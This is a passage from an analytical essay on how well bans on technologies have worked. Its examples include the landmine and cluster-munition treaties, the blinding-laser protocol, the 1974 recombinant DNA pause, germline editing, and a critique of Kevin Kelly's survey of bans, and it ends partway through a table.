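Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,300 in 2013. They rose to 6,929 in 2025, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). About 84 per cent of the victims were civilians. At least 1,955 people died, as Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reported.

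Half of the casualties in 2025 were in Myanmar and Syria, which have never joined the convention. Armed groups, which cannot join it, cause much of the harm elsewhere. In 2024 improvised mines killed or injured 2,077 people, more than any other type, while factory-made antipersonnel mines accounted for 1,540. The convention also doesn't fully explain the earlier fall. Angola's civil war ended in 2002, for example, and armies usually stop laying mines when the fighting ends, even without a treaty.

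### Five countries leave

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the convention. They wrote that military threats to the NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had "significantly increased", and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister announced similar plans on 1 April, but said the country faced no immediate military threat. The three Baltic states gave formal notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Each withdrawal took effect six months later, ending with Poland's on 20 February 2026.

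Some of these countries' armed forces had recently seen no need to withdraw. In January 2024 Latvia's commander said that the army had far more efficient weapons, that mines worked poorly against armoured infantry and that soldiers would have to watch the minefields day and night. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could defend itself without withdrawing. The Finnish Defence Forces had written in 2022 that they did not regard mines as a critical capability.

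The fighting in Ukraine does not fully explain the change of mind, because the Latvian and Estonian assessments came after Russian minefields had helped to stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in the summer of 2023. European governments became less confident of American protection in early 2025, which may have mattered more.

The convention's rules also gave them a reason to leave early. If a country is at war when its six months' notice runs out, it remains bound until the war ends. The rule was meant to stop members from abandoning the ban when it mattered most, but it means that a government that thinks it might want mines in a future war has to leave while it is at peace, even if its generals have no current use for them.

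The withdrawals were lawful, so the objections were mostly humanitarian and political. At least 22 members expressed concern. The president of the Red Cross warned that the consensus against mines was starting to fracture and disputed that any mine is safe for civilians.

The ban still delayed these countries' efforts to rearm with mines. Finland and Poland joined only in 2012, and each destroyed about a million mines. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have now said they will make new ones.

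### Ukraine's attempted suspension

Ukraine could not withdraw because it was already at war. On 18 July 2025 it notified the United Nations that it was suspending the convention until the war with Russia was over. It argued that it had joined relying on a 1994 promise by Russia, Britain and the United States not to use force against it. It said the invasion was therefore a "fundamental change of circumstances", which under the Vienna Convention, the main agreement on treaty law, can release a state from a treaty.

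The International Campaign to Ban Landmines argues that suspending the Ottawa Convention during a war is unlawful. The convention applies "under any circumstances", allows no reservations and has no procedure for suspension. It was also written for wars, so even an unprovoked invasion is hardly an unforeseen circumstance.

The campaign adds that the Vienna Convention's rule does not apply during armed conflict, but this is a weaker argument against Ukraine than the wording of the Ottawa Convention. The article the campaign cites only leaves open questions that arise from the outbreak of hostilities.

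Ukraine was already in breach before the 2022 invasion because it had missed its 2010 deadline for destroying its stockpile. In November and December 2024, the United States announced two shipments of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine. Ukrainian volunteers were also 3D-printing small mines for drones to drop, and one group was raising money to make 10,000 of them. Destroying stockpiles matters less if workshops can easily make new mines.

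Russia, which never joined, has laid mines on a much larger scale. Almost a quarter of Ukraine's territory may contain mines or unexploded ordnance.

By late 2026 Ukraine still maintained that it had suspended the convention, while Canada and the United Nations still maintained that it could not do so. Lebanon had joined in May 2026, as Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) notes, bringing the membership to 162. Despite the withdrawals, this was only four below the peak. The bigger loss was that every member bordering Russia by land, except Norway and Russia's ally Belarus, had left the convention or declared it suspended.

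### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets. Some bomblets fail to explode on landing and then act much like landmines. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, signed in Oslo in 2008, forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer these weapons. It exempts a munition with fewer than ten bomblets if each is heavy, can find a single target and can disable itself. This exemption let European armies keep some modern anti-tank shells as a substitute for the banned weapons.

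About 110 countries have joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions. By the end of 2023 they had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, nearly 1.5 million munitions. The United States, Russia, China and Ukraine stayed out. Russia used cluster munitions widely from the start of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and Ukraine used some too.

In July 2023 President Biden agreed to send American cluster shells to Ukraine because Ukraine was running short of ordinary shells. More shipments followed in 2023 and 2024. Neither country was breaking the convention, but Biden had to override an American rule against exporting cluster munitions that leave more than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded. The Pentagon put the failure rate of these shells at no more than 2.35 per cent. At that rate, a thousand shells with 72 bomblets each would leave about 1,700 live bomblets on the ground.

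Lithuania gave notice in September 2024 and on 6 March 2025 became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It had no cluster munitions, but its government argued that it should not rule out a weapon that Russia was using. Leaving also aligned Lithuania with its neighbours Latvia, Estonia, Poland and Finland, which had never joined. The joint recommendation to leave the landmine convention came twelve days after Lithuania's withdrawal. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Yusupov, 2026) reported new risks in 2026 that states would buy cluster munitions and that the weapons would spread.

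### What the laser protocol forbids

By the early 1990s several armies had lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs, and engineers knew that a similar beam could destroy a person's retina from far away. States adopted a protocol against blinding lasers on 13 October 1995, and it took effect in July 1998.

The protocol forbids using laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whether blinding is their only combat function or one of several. This wording avoids the "sole object" loophole of the 1899 gas declaration. The protocol also forbids transferring such weapons to anyone, but it does not forbid making or owning them, and it has no inspections.

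Several definitions narrow the ban:

- Permanent blindness means a serious and incurable loss of sight, with vision worse than 20/200 using both eyes. Someone with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet away to read what a normal eye can read from 200.
- The ban covers weapons designed to blind the naked eye or an eye with ordinary glasses. A soldier looking through binoculars or a gunsight has less protection.
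- Armies may aim lasers at cameras, sensors and other optical equipment. If this blinds somebody incidentally, it is not a breach, though armies must take feasible precautions to avoid it.

Dazzlers, which temporarily overwhelm a person's sight, are also legal. Sandberg thinks they may partly circumvent the protocol. The same device can injure at close range and dazzle farther away, because the beam spreads as it travels. For example, the beam of a hypothetical 200-milliwatt green laser might widen by 5 millimetres for every metre.

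| Distance | Width of beam | Milliwatts per square centimetre | Compared with the usual safety limit for a brief exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1 cm | 255 | About 100 times the limit |
| 20 m | 10 cm | 2.5 | About at the limit |
| 100 m | 50 cm | 0.1 | About a twenty-fifth of the limit |

A dazzling laser that may make a driver stop at 100 metres could burn the driver's retina at 2 metres. The law classifies such a laser by what its makers designed it to do, which an enemy may find hard to establish.

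### Why states accepted the laser ban

Most bans on weapons follow visible harm. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* treats the laser protocol as a major exception, and cites research by Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer that found the protocol's supporters based their case on the suffering of soldiers rather than danger to civilians. One argument for forbidding blinding, even of soldiers whom it is legal to kill, is that many wounded soldiers recover, whereas doctors can do little for a destroyed retina.

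Armies also had selfish reasons to agree. A cheap laser could have blinded the pilots of a rich air force, so the best-equipped countries had a lot to lose if the weapon spread. They gave up little by banning it, because they could still shoot enemy soldiers, dazzle them or destroy their sensors. Scharre and Lamberth, who think the ban has worked remarkably well so far, also credit its simplicity, since each side knows what the other expects of it.

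Blinding lasers had attracted some interest before the protocol banned them. In 1995 a Chinese state company was advertising a portable laser that could injure eyes at two or three kilometres, and the Red Cross thought that production and spread of such weapons "appeared imminent". In the same month that states adopted the protocol, the Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser meant to find and disable enemy optics. It could have blinded people looking through those optics, but the finished protocol would arguably have allowed it, so the controversy may have deprived the US Army of a weapon it could legally have kept.

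These examples suggest that the ban prevented some development and sales. They don't show that armies would have used blinding lasers often, and the small number of projects suggests that demand was modest. The protocol is good evidence that states can ban a weapon early when they still have cheap alternatives and few soldiers or firms depend on it. It is much weaker evidence that they can ban weapons that promise a large advantage, such as autonomous weapons. Talks on those in November 2026 fell short of a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

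### Did countries outside the treaties change?

Critics argue that such treaties bind only countries that do not need the weapon. The withdrawals support this view, since five countries that gave up mines while they felt safe wanted the option back once they felt threatened. But many countries that never joined also changed their behavior, which suggests the critics are only partly right.

The United States scattered more than 100,000 mines in the 1991 Gulf War. It had mines available when it invaded Iraq in 2003 but is not known to have used any antipersonnel mines. Roughly a dozen governments were laying antipersonnel mines around 2000. In the year to October 2018, the campaign's researchers confirmed new use by only one government, Myanmar's.

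Some manufacturers also stopped production in countries that had not joined the relevant treaty. Singapore Technologies Engineering, a government-linked firm, said in 2015 that it no longer made antipersonnel mines. In 2016 Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, ended production, partly blaming a political climate that made it hard to get foreign sales approved.

Other signs of change are less convincing. In December 2024, 173 countries supported the yearly United Nations resolution in favour of the landmine convention, including at least nine that had not joined the convention. One of these, Singapore, said it still thought a blanket ban might be counterproductive. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, five years before the convention, so the convention can't have caused that decision, though the same revulsion at the mines may have led to both.

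Countries outside the ban have also found it easy to abandon restraint. The campaign removed the United States from its list of mine producers in 2014, restored it in 2020 after President Trump changed the policy, and removed it again in 2022 after President Biden reversed that change. India and Pakistan laid huge numbers of mines along their border when they nearly went to war in 2001 and 2002. Russia returned to using mines in Ukraine, on a larger scale than any government had in years.

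Stigma therefore seems to have restrained countries outside the treaties mainly in smaller wars, where mines and cluster munitions were of little use to them, and much less when they expected to fight a large army on land. Giving up weapons a country does not need can still save lives. Many of the 55 million mines that treaty members destroyed were surplus, and governments had often sold or given such mines to countries and armed groups that used them.

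## Genetic engineering, from the 1974 pause to edited babies

In 1974 biologists paused some of their own experiments, although no law required it and nobody had been harmed. The pause lasted seven months and ended with safety rules that let most of the work resume. People who want to halt other research, including work on AI, often cite it as a model. It has been harder to restrict germline editing, which changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos in ways that descendants inherit. Most countries with relevant rules forbid using it to start a pregnancy, but a Chinese scientist has produced three edited children, and several companies are working towards more.

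### Berg's experiment and the 1974 letter

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined from different organisms. In the early 1970s the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg made some from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and a virus that infects bacteria. Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, worried that if such DNA got into *E. coli*, the bacterium might carry tumour genes into the people handling it. Laboratories grow *E. coli* routinely, and it also lives in the human gut. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg had not planned to put the DNA into bacteria, but he held off because he could not be sure his staff were safe. He also knew that many people in the field were now biochemists, who tended to treat viruses as chemical reagents and lacked microbiologists' safety habits.

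By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put recombinant DNA into *E. coli*. They used a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy and sometimes pass to each other. It carried a gene for resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline, and the bacteria copied it and became resistant. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and its president asked Berg for advice.

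Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter in the journal *Science*, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria

The eleven signatories asked only for caution with other animal DNA. The pause was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them, and an international meeting would review the question early in 1975. The signatories admitted that their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments would have to wait.

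Time's *Doomsday* compared this to Leo Szilard's 1939 campaign against publishing on nuclear fission. One refusal ended that campaign, whereas the National Library of Medicine reports that everyone observed the 1974 pause, despite many protests. The biologists had several advantages. Cohen and Boyer, who had the most to gain from continuing, both signed the letter. No war was approaching, and most research in the field could continue. Because a meeting was promised, nobody was agreeing to wait indefinitely.

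### Asilomar and the rules of 1976

The meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 150 scientists attended, along with some lawyers and 16 journalists. Most of the scientists agreed to resume the work if the precautions for each experiment matched its estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of precaution.

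| Risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Combining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Combining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates a spray |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs inside, weakened bacteria |
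| High | Making a virulent human pathogen resistant to another antibiotic | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste |

Experiments remained off limits if they used DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, genes for toxins, or more than ten litres of bacteria that could make something harmful.

Using weakened bacteria was probably the most important idea at Asilomar. Biologists thought they could breed strains of *E. coli* that would die outside the laboratory, so that an escape would matter much less. In July 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, issued rules that required such strains for some experiments, with only about one bacterium in 100 million able to survive outside. A litre of dense culture can contain a trillion bacteria, so a spill could still leave about 10,000 survivors, which helps explain the caution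 about large volumes.

That same summer Harvard University was planning a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for moderately risky experiments. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, objected, and in July the city council imposed a three-month moratorium on the riskier recombinant DNA work, which it later extended. A board of local residents heard evidence from both sides and recommended allowing the work under the NIH rules with a few additions. The council passed an ordinance to that effect in February 1977. The National Library of Medicine writes that none of the legal controls legislators proposed in the 1970s became law, but the Cambridge ordinance did. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so the moratorium did little lasting damage to the field there.

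Experience with engineered bacteria soon suggested the dangers were small, as many scientists had expected. The NIH relaxed its rules in stages from 1979, and within a few years most experiments needed no special approval. Insulin from engineered bacteria went on sale in 1982.

The pause succeeded as a moratorium, since it ended after scientists had agreed on ways to contain the hazards. It is harder to show that the pause prevented harm, because the feared experiments turned out to be much safer than people had thought. Berg believed the early caution helped the field by calming public fears and giving laboratories common rules.

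### Why scientists complied, and what Asilomar left out

After Asilomar, scientists had practical as well as moral reasons to follow the rules. The NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw funding from anyone who broke the rules. Researchers were also used to taking guidance from its committees. Sandberg notes that bans in general affect research more than they affect technologies already in use, because researchers usually work openly and want funding and prestige.

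Not every laboratory complied once large commercial rewards seemed possible. In 1977 a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with an approved plasmid, but the lapse became public only months later.

Critics objected that Asilomar's organisers concentrated on laboratory safety and set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings. The narrow agenda probably made it easier to agree in four days. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to impose the pause and to lift it. Cambridge's residents showed that outsiders could handle the technical questions, and they reached much the same conclusion as the scientists.

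The failure to address weapons was more serious. Soviet scientists came to Asilomar while their government was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme, in breach of a treaty that was about to take effect. That programme later engineered pathogens to resist antibiotics, work similar to one of the experiments the 1974 letter had asked scientists to defer. Unlike biologists who depended on NIH grants, Soviet military laboratories had no good reason to follow the rules.

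### CRISPR and the first edited embryos

The ethics of altering human beings became an urgent question after 2012, when scientists turned a bacterial defence system called CRISPR into a gene-editing tool. It works in three steps:

1. A short piece of RNA, a molecule similar to DNA, guides a cutting enzyme to a matching stretch of the cell's DNA.
2. The enzyme cuts both strands.
3. The cell repairs the cut. It often makes small mistakes that disable the gene, but it may instead copy a corrected sequence that the scientist has supplied.

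Doctors already use CRISPR on cells that patients do not pass on to their children. In 2023 American regulators approved Casgevy, a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease. If such a treatment goes wrong, it harms only the patient. An edit to an embryo can end up in every cell of the body, including the eggs or sperm, so the person's children can inherit it.

In April 2015 a team led by Junjiu Huang in Guangzhou reported the first attempt to edit human embryos. They used embryos that could not have developed into babies and tried to repair a gene that causes a blood disorder. Of the 54 embryos they tested, CRISPR had cut the gene in 28, and only a few contained the corrected sequence. The team also found many unintended changes and concluded that the method was not ready for clinical use.

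That December an international summit in Washington considered what to allow. Its organisers supported laboratory research on embryos but said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society about the proposed use. They did not specify who would decide when society agreed.

### He Jiankui's experiment

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Some people inherit two copies of a broken version of the gene, which makes them highly resistant to the virus.

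None of He's changes to the gene matched the well-studied natural version, and nobody had tested whether they would keep out HIV. His own data showed that one twin had changes in both copies, while the other still had a normal copy and so probably had little protection. There was also little medical need. The twins' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent him from passing it on by washing the sperm before fertilisation.

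A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for illegal medical practice and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* recounts that the court also revealed a third edited baby. The existing restraints had failed to prevent the births. The 2015 statement was only advice, and China's rules against using edited embryos had no specific criminal penalty until 2021.

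### The 2019 call and the spread of laws

In March 2019 CRISPR specialists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a moratorium on germline editing, as the Genetic Literacy Project's *Call for moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019) reported. The group, which included Paul Berg, wanted governments to promise not to allow any edited pregnancies for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could approve a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries and found broad support at home. Laboratory research could continue.

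Some prominent scientists opposed edited pregnancies but declined to support the call. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, thought fixed rules would be hard to change as the science improved. Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR editing, preferred strict regulation to a moratorium that might last indefinitely and offer no route to responsible use. The proposal had a time limit and a procedure for approving exceptions, so her objection applies less to it than to moratoria in general.

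Many countries already had laws on the subject, some older than CRISPR. In a survey published in 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found relevant rules in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, although five of those allowed possible exceptions. No country expressly permitted it. Governments were more evenly divided on research, with 23 countries banning editing embryos in the laboratory and 11 expressly allowing it.

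The United States blocks trials involving edited embryos through a paragraph of about a hundred words that Congress has attached to its yearly spending bills since 2015. Anyone who wants to test a new treatment on people must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The paragraph forbids the FDA to acknowledge an application that involves edited embryos, so the trial cannot lawfully begin. Congress has to renew it every year. In 2019 a House subcommittee removed it from a draft bill, and the full committee put it back a few weeks later.

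### Cloning and mirror life

The bans on human reproductive cloning that followed the birth of Dolly the sheep have held much better, and nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby, even in the United States. The country has no federal law specifically against reproductive cloning, although the FDA claims authority over it and some states ban it. The American case supports Sandberg's explanation that demand is very low.

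The technical dangers of cloning help keep demand low. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs, and cloned animals often die early in development, though companies still sell cloned dogs and cats to people who accept such losses. Few people want a child who is a genetic copy of someone else, but many want a child without a particular disease, so a ban on germline editing has to overcome more demand than a ban on human cloning.

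In December 2024, 38 scientists recommended that nobody try to make a mirror bacterium or fund the attempt. They thought making one was at least a decade away. The molecules of living things have a consistent handedness. Proteins, for example, consist of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite handedness throughout, so immune systems might fail to recognise it, and many of the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not attack it. The scientists feared that it could spread widely and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants.

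Several of the scientists had worked in the field, and Kate Adamala had abandoned her own project to build a mirror cell. As in 1974, people were giving up work they wanted to do. They were also acting much earlier, before any industry or patients depended on the technology. It is hard to decide which research to stop. Mirror-image molecules could make long-lasting medicines and are harmless in themselves, but a laboratory that learned to make all the parts of a mirror cell would be much closer to making the cell.

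### The companies and the embryos of 2026

On 27 May 2025 three organisations that represent scientists and companies in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on germline editing. One of them, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025), cited the lack of evidence that the procedure was safe, the small number of useful cases while other therapies were improving, and the absence of a global ethical consensus. The call followed a conference that included scientists and bioethicists, according to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025).

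These organisations also had professional reasons to want a moratorium. Many of their members develop treatments for people who already have a genetic disease, and another scandal over edited babies could damage the whole field. Their call has no legal force, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out, but the organisations hoped it would guide legislatures.

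Companies went ahead anyway. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes three that were considering embryo editing in 2025:

- Manhattan Genomics said it would prevent thousands of diseases and campaigned to change the American funding rule. It closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. One of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics, which promises to work only in the United States and within the law.
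- Preventive says it wants to find out whether it can correct serious genetic conditions safely. Its investors include Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase.
- Bootstrap Bio advertises the prospect of taller and smarter children.

*Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, September 2026) reported that Origin Genomics was trying to prove that the benefits of its technology outweighed the risks. The best evidence so far about those risks came out the same month. A team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University had used base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands, on embryos that it did not intend to implant. In some experiments the editing worked in every cell and the embryo appeared to develop normally.

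But Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* reports that the editor also made unwanted changes, including some large deletions, though far fewer than CRISPR had caused. The early version of the study, released in June, had reported no large deletions. Some embryos stopped developing when the team delivered the editor as RNA rather than protein. Egli concluded that the method was not currently safe for making a baby.

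The biologist Alexis Komor told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American universities and that Egli's team might have broken it. If such an agreement existed, it was never strict. Egli's laboratory first tried CRISPR on embryos about ten years ago, and a team in Oregon reported similar work in 2017. The Dickey-Wicker amendment bars federal money for embryo research, but Egli got funding for the new study from foundations, foreign institutes and a company that tests embryos.

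### What could wear down a germline ban

Safety is currently the most widely accepted reason for the ban. One serious problem is mosaicism, in which an embryo's cells end up with different edits. A clinic can remove only a few cells for testing without destroying the embryo, so the test may miss a dangerous change in the rest. The lack of reported problems in He's twins is weak evidence that editing is safe, because some harms might appear only decades later or in the twins' own children.

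Estimates of how soon these problems will be solved differ widely. In June 2025 Max Berry, co-founder of the company Nucleostream, said a well-funded group could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. He was estimating when someone could do it, not when it would be safe. That month Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who now advises Preventive, thought the technology was three to five years from clinical use. The three gene-therapy organisations expected the necessary research to take much more than a decade.

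Embryo screening weakens the medical case for editing, because couples who use IVF can already test their embryos and implant one without the disease. How well this works depends on the parents' genes. A recessive disease requires two faulty copies of a gene, while a dominant disease requires only one. The table assumes that a couple has three embryos to test.

| Parents | Chance that each embryo has the disease-causing combination | Chance that all three do |
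|---|---|---|
| Each has one faulty copy of a recessive gene | 25% | 1.6% |
| One has one faulty copy of a dominant gene | 50% | 12.5% |
| Both have two faulty copies of a recessive gene | 100% | 100% |
| One has two faulty copies of a dominant gene | 100% | 100% |

Only couples in the last two rows cannot benefit from screening, and they are rare. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 diseases, which estimated that such couples would have fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. A 2020 report by American and British academies suggested there could be up to 200 such couples in India for one blood disorder and perhaps thousands in sub-Saharan Africa for sickle cell disease. The number may grow as treatments let more people with genetic diseases live long enough to have children. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* notes that patients treated by editing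 their own cells can still pass on the original mutation.

Amato would eventually extend editing to people who produce few embryos, such as older women, so that they need fewer rounds of IVF. This would create a much larger market, but clinics would have to edit the embryos before they were old enough to test, so they would edit healthy ones as well. If both parents carry one faulty copy of a recessive gene, three-quarters of the embryos would not need the edit.

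The largest potential demand is for enhancement. Berry argued that editing has hardly any medical benefit because screening is usually enough, and that parents will want it for traits such as height and intelligence. Intelligence depends on many genes and on upbringing, so a few edits might achieve little. Some parents might pay for them anyway, and others might follow for fear that their children would fall behind. The ethicist Ben Hurlbut expects many parents to use the technology reluctantly, for example to spare a child from racial discrimination by changing its skin colour.

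Clinics abroad could make national bans easy to evade. Something similar has already happened with mitochondrial donation, which replaces an egg's faulty mitochondria (cell structures with a little DNA of their own) with a donor's. The American funding rule blocks this procedure too, but in 2016 the New York doctor John Zhang announced a birth after transferring the embryo in Mexico. Preventive has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates, and Bootstrap Bio has discussed trials on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. An edited pregnancy would also be hard to detect, because the child would look like any other. The world learned about He's twins because people involved were willing to talk about them.

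Private rules may help where laws do not reach. The Broad Institute, which licenses some of the main editing tools, forbids its licensees to use them on the human germline. This could deter a company that wants investors and customers in rich countries, though it would do less to stop a clinic that didn't care about patents. Laws can also allow exceptions. Britain approved mitochondrial donation under a licensing system in 2015, while keeping its ban on pregnancies from embryos with edited nuclear DNA. By July 2025, eight babies had been born there after the procedure.

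Banning embryo research as well as pregnancies from edited embryos would slow the improvement of editing tools, but it would have prevented Egli's team from discovering some of the tools' dangers. A ban on the pregnancies alone is easier to define, because it prohibits one distinct act, transferring an edited embryo to a womb. It also leaves scientists free to solve the safety problems that currently justify it. If they succeed, people who want to keep the ban will need an objection that applies even to a safe procedure, such as its effect on inequality or on how parents regard their children. Governments will probably find it harder to agree on such objections than on safety.

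## How often bans fail: what the surveys show

Most of the bans described so far are well known because something memorable happened to them, so they can't show how often bans fail. To find out, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, and a researcher, Michele McGinnis, searched in 2004 for large-scale bans on technologies over the previous thousand years. Kelly called a ban large-scale if a culture, religious group or nation had officially forbidden a specific technology, and left out bans by individuals and small localities. They found about 40, and Kelly published the results on his blog, The Technium, in February 2006.

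The banned technologies included crossbows, guns, bathtubs, blood transfusions and the internet. Kelly concluded that bans don't last much longer than a technology normally takes to become obsolete. A few lasted for centuries, but technology changed just as slowly then. He also plotted the length of each ban against the year it began and concluded that bans have grown shorter as technological change has sped up.

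Kelly repeated these findings in his book *What Technology Wants* (2010), which argues that technology as a whole has tendencies of its own. Historians of technology would almost unanimously reject that idea, according to a review in American Scientist (2011). But the survey can be judged separately, and its fairly modest main conclusion is that people can postpone a technology but can't stop it. Kelly accepted that a delay may be worth having, and that it is much harder to tell whether bans work while they last.

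He also thought that a technology banned in one place moves to another. In 1299, for example, Florence forbade its bankers to use Arabic numerals in their accounts, but the rest of Italy eagerly adopted them. That spread makes the ban a failure only if Florence wanted to stop the numerals from being used anywhere, and it may have wanted only to make its own bankers' account books harder to falsify.

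### Why recent bans look short

Kelly's chart includes only bans that had ended, so a ban that began in 1990 could appear on it only if it had lasted 16 years or less. This would make recent bans look short even if bans were lasting as long as before.

Suppose that a ban is equally likely to last any length of time from 0 to 200 years, no matter when it begins. A survey made T years after a group of bans began will include only those that lasted less than T years. If T is below 200, their average length is T/2. The table shows the results for a survey made in 2006.

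| Year the bans began | Years until the survey | Share that had ended | Average length of those that had ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 206 | 100% | 100 years |
| 1900 | 106 | 53% | 53 years |
| 1950 | 56 | 28% | 28 years |
| 1990 | 16 | 8% | 8 years |

Bans that began in 1990 are just as durable as those that began in 1800, but the average duration in the chart falls from 100 years to 8 because the chart leaves out bans still in force. These include 92 of every 100 bans that began in 1990.

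Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They keep these patients in the data and record that each survived at least as long as the trial lasted. Kelly could have done the same by comparing the share of bans from each period that lasted at least 16 years. In the made-up example, that share is 92 per cent for every period.

The chart left out some important bans, including the Biological Weapons Convention and the submarine protocol. By 2006 the convention had been in force for 31 years and the protocol for almost 70, though states had seriously violated both.

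Bans may really have become shorter between 1300 and 1700. Bans that began in either year had plenty of time to end, so leaving out unfinished bans does not explain why the later ones might be shorter. But this part of the trend depends on very few long bans, and some of those are doubtful.

### Doubtful cases and missing ones

Kelly named three bans that lasted for centuries:

- **Guns in Japan.** The blog post gives this ban one century and the book gives it three. Historians now describe a licensing system under which villagers kept thousands of guns.
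- **Ocean-going ships in Ming China.** Kelly gives this three centuries, but the Ming dynasty lasted only 276 years, and it legalised much private sea trade in 1567.
- **Silk in Italy.** Kelly gives this two centuries. The blog post says the ban covered reeling, which unwinds the thread from the cocoon, while the book says it covered spinning.

The crossbow ban has a similar problem. *What Technology Wants* lists its duration as fifty years, but the canon of 1139 had no end date, and Pope Gregory IX included it in his official collection of church law 95 years later.

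Even when the dates are right, the end of a ban does not always mean it failed. The biologists' pause of 1974 succeeded, though it would be one of the shortest bans on the chart.

The total of 40 is also far too low by Kelly's own definition, which includes any national ban. By 2020, 75 countries had prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos, and adding these alone would nearly triple his total. If he counted them as one ban because they forbid the same thing, the total depends on how he grouped the rules. Partial bans are also hard to count, and Keller and Appelman (2026) observe in *An anatomy of digital technology bans* that bans on digital technologies are rarely complete.

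Finally, spectacular failures are easier to find than successes that drew little attention. If 50 out of 100 bans fail, and a survey finds 80 per cent of the failures but only 20 per cent of the successes, it will count 40 failures and 10 successes and report a failure rate of 80 per cent instead of the true 50 per cent.

### Lists of restraint

Other researchers have collected cases in which people held back. The longest list is by Matthijs Maas, who said it had about 160 candidate cases, many of which needed much more analysis.

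Official bans are only one of the causes Maas considers. The examples in his Verfassungsblog essay also include:

- the flying shuttle, which weavers got only in 1733, after five thousand years of weaving without it, apparently because nobody had thought of it
- electric cars, which sold as well as petrol cars in the United States in the 1900s and then declined, which Maas attributes to the masculine image of petrol cars and the appeal of touring
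- a Soviet forerunner of the internet, which a government committee cancelled
- a ten-gigaton bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, which nobody built.

Maas concludes that people have shown more restraint than their rational interests would predict. The list supports a weaker claim, that restraint has many causes and is more common than most people remember. To show that restraint is more common than those interests would predict, he would also need to count the times when people had similar reasons to hold back and went ahead anyway.

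AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has examined fewer cases in more depth. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger wrote three studies in the series *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). Each covers a technology that seemed very valuable but that people rejected or slowed over concerns such as ethics or the safety of others. The table's values come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

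| Technology | What held it back | Estimated value given up | Did an official ban stop it? |
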